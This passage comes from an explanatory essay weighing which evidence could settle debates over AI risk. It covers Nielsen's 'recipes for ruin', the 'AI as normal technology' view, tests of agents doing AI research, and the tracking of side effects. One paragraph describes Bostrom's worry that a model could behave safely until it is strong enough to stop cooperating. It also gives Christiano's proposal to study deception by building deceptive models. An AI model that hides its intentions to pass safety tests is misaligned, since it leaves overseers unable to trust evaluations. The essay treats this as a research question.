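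His argument rests largely on intuition, which is its weakness, as he acknowledges. He suspects that physicists and chemists find recipes for ruin more plausible than economists do because they have a better sense of what might remain undiscovered in nature. He also explains why a detailed case is hard to make. If people can already describe a route to disaster, finding it doesn't require superhuman intelligence, and anyone who finds such a route has good reason not to publish it. Both points are reasonable, but they would apply equally well if no recipe existed.

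The historical record also gives Nielsen's argument only limited support. In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through". Nielsen agrees that people have handled such problems surprisingly well, and says he would probably leave the issue to later generations if superintelligence were not approaching.

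### What evidence would divide them

Much of the evidence people cite in this debate is consistent with both sides. The philosopher Dan Williams notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine claims about where AI is heading with claims about how fast and how far it will go. A better model supports the claims about direction, but Kapoor and colleagues largely accept those, and a disappointing model doesn't refute either side. When interest in the thesis that AI is a normal technology surged after the release of GPT-5, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* called the surge strange, because the thesis had never depended on whether one model was impressive.

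AI's ability to do AI research would be more informative. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and its progress on open-ended work. They have begun testing whether agents can do open-ended AI research, and in their first results expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models. If reviewers start accepting the papers and AI development then accelerates, there will be less time to correct mistakes, and the case that AI is a normal technology will be much weaker. If the papers improve but development doesn't speed up, something else must be limiting it, as they would predict. The test could miss an acceleration that comes from many small, easily checked improvements instead of good papers.

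Good behavior is harder to interpret in more capable models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that people might see AI become safer as it became smarter, and trust it just before it was strong enough to stop cooperating. A safe model and one waiting for an opportunity to stop cooperating would pass the same tests. But Christiano argues that researchers can study deception in advance, for example by building models to deceive and checking which methods expose them. If those methods kept working on models that were better at hiding deception, a good test result would be stronger evidence that a model is safe.

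Developers could also record every side effect they find, with the dates when it first appeared, when they noticed it and when they fixed it. Grace's optimism would gain support if the delays stayed short compared with the time between models and the worst cases did not become more severe. Longer delays or worse cases would favor her later view. Recording harmless side effects too would avoid the bias toward memorable disasters.

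None of this would test Nielsen's claim very well. If the annual chance of finding a recipe for ruin were 0.1%, there would be a 98% chance of finding none in the next 20 years, so that outcome would barely distinguish his view from Pinker's. Accidents like the mousepox experiment are more common and therefore provide more evidence. Researchers could track how often they happen and whether a defense was available each time.
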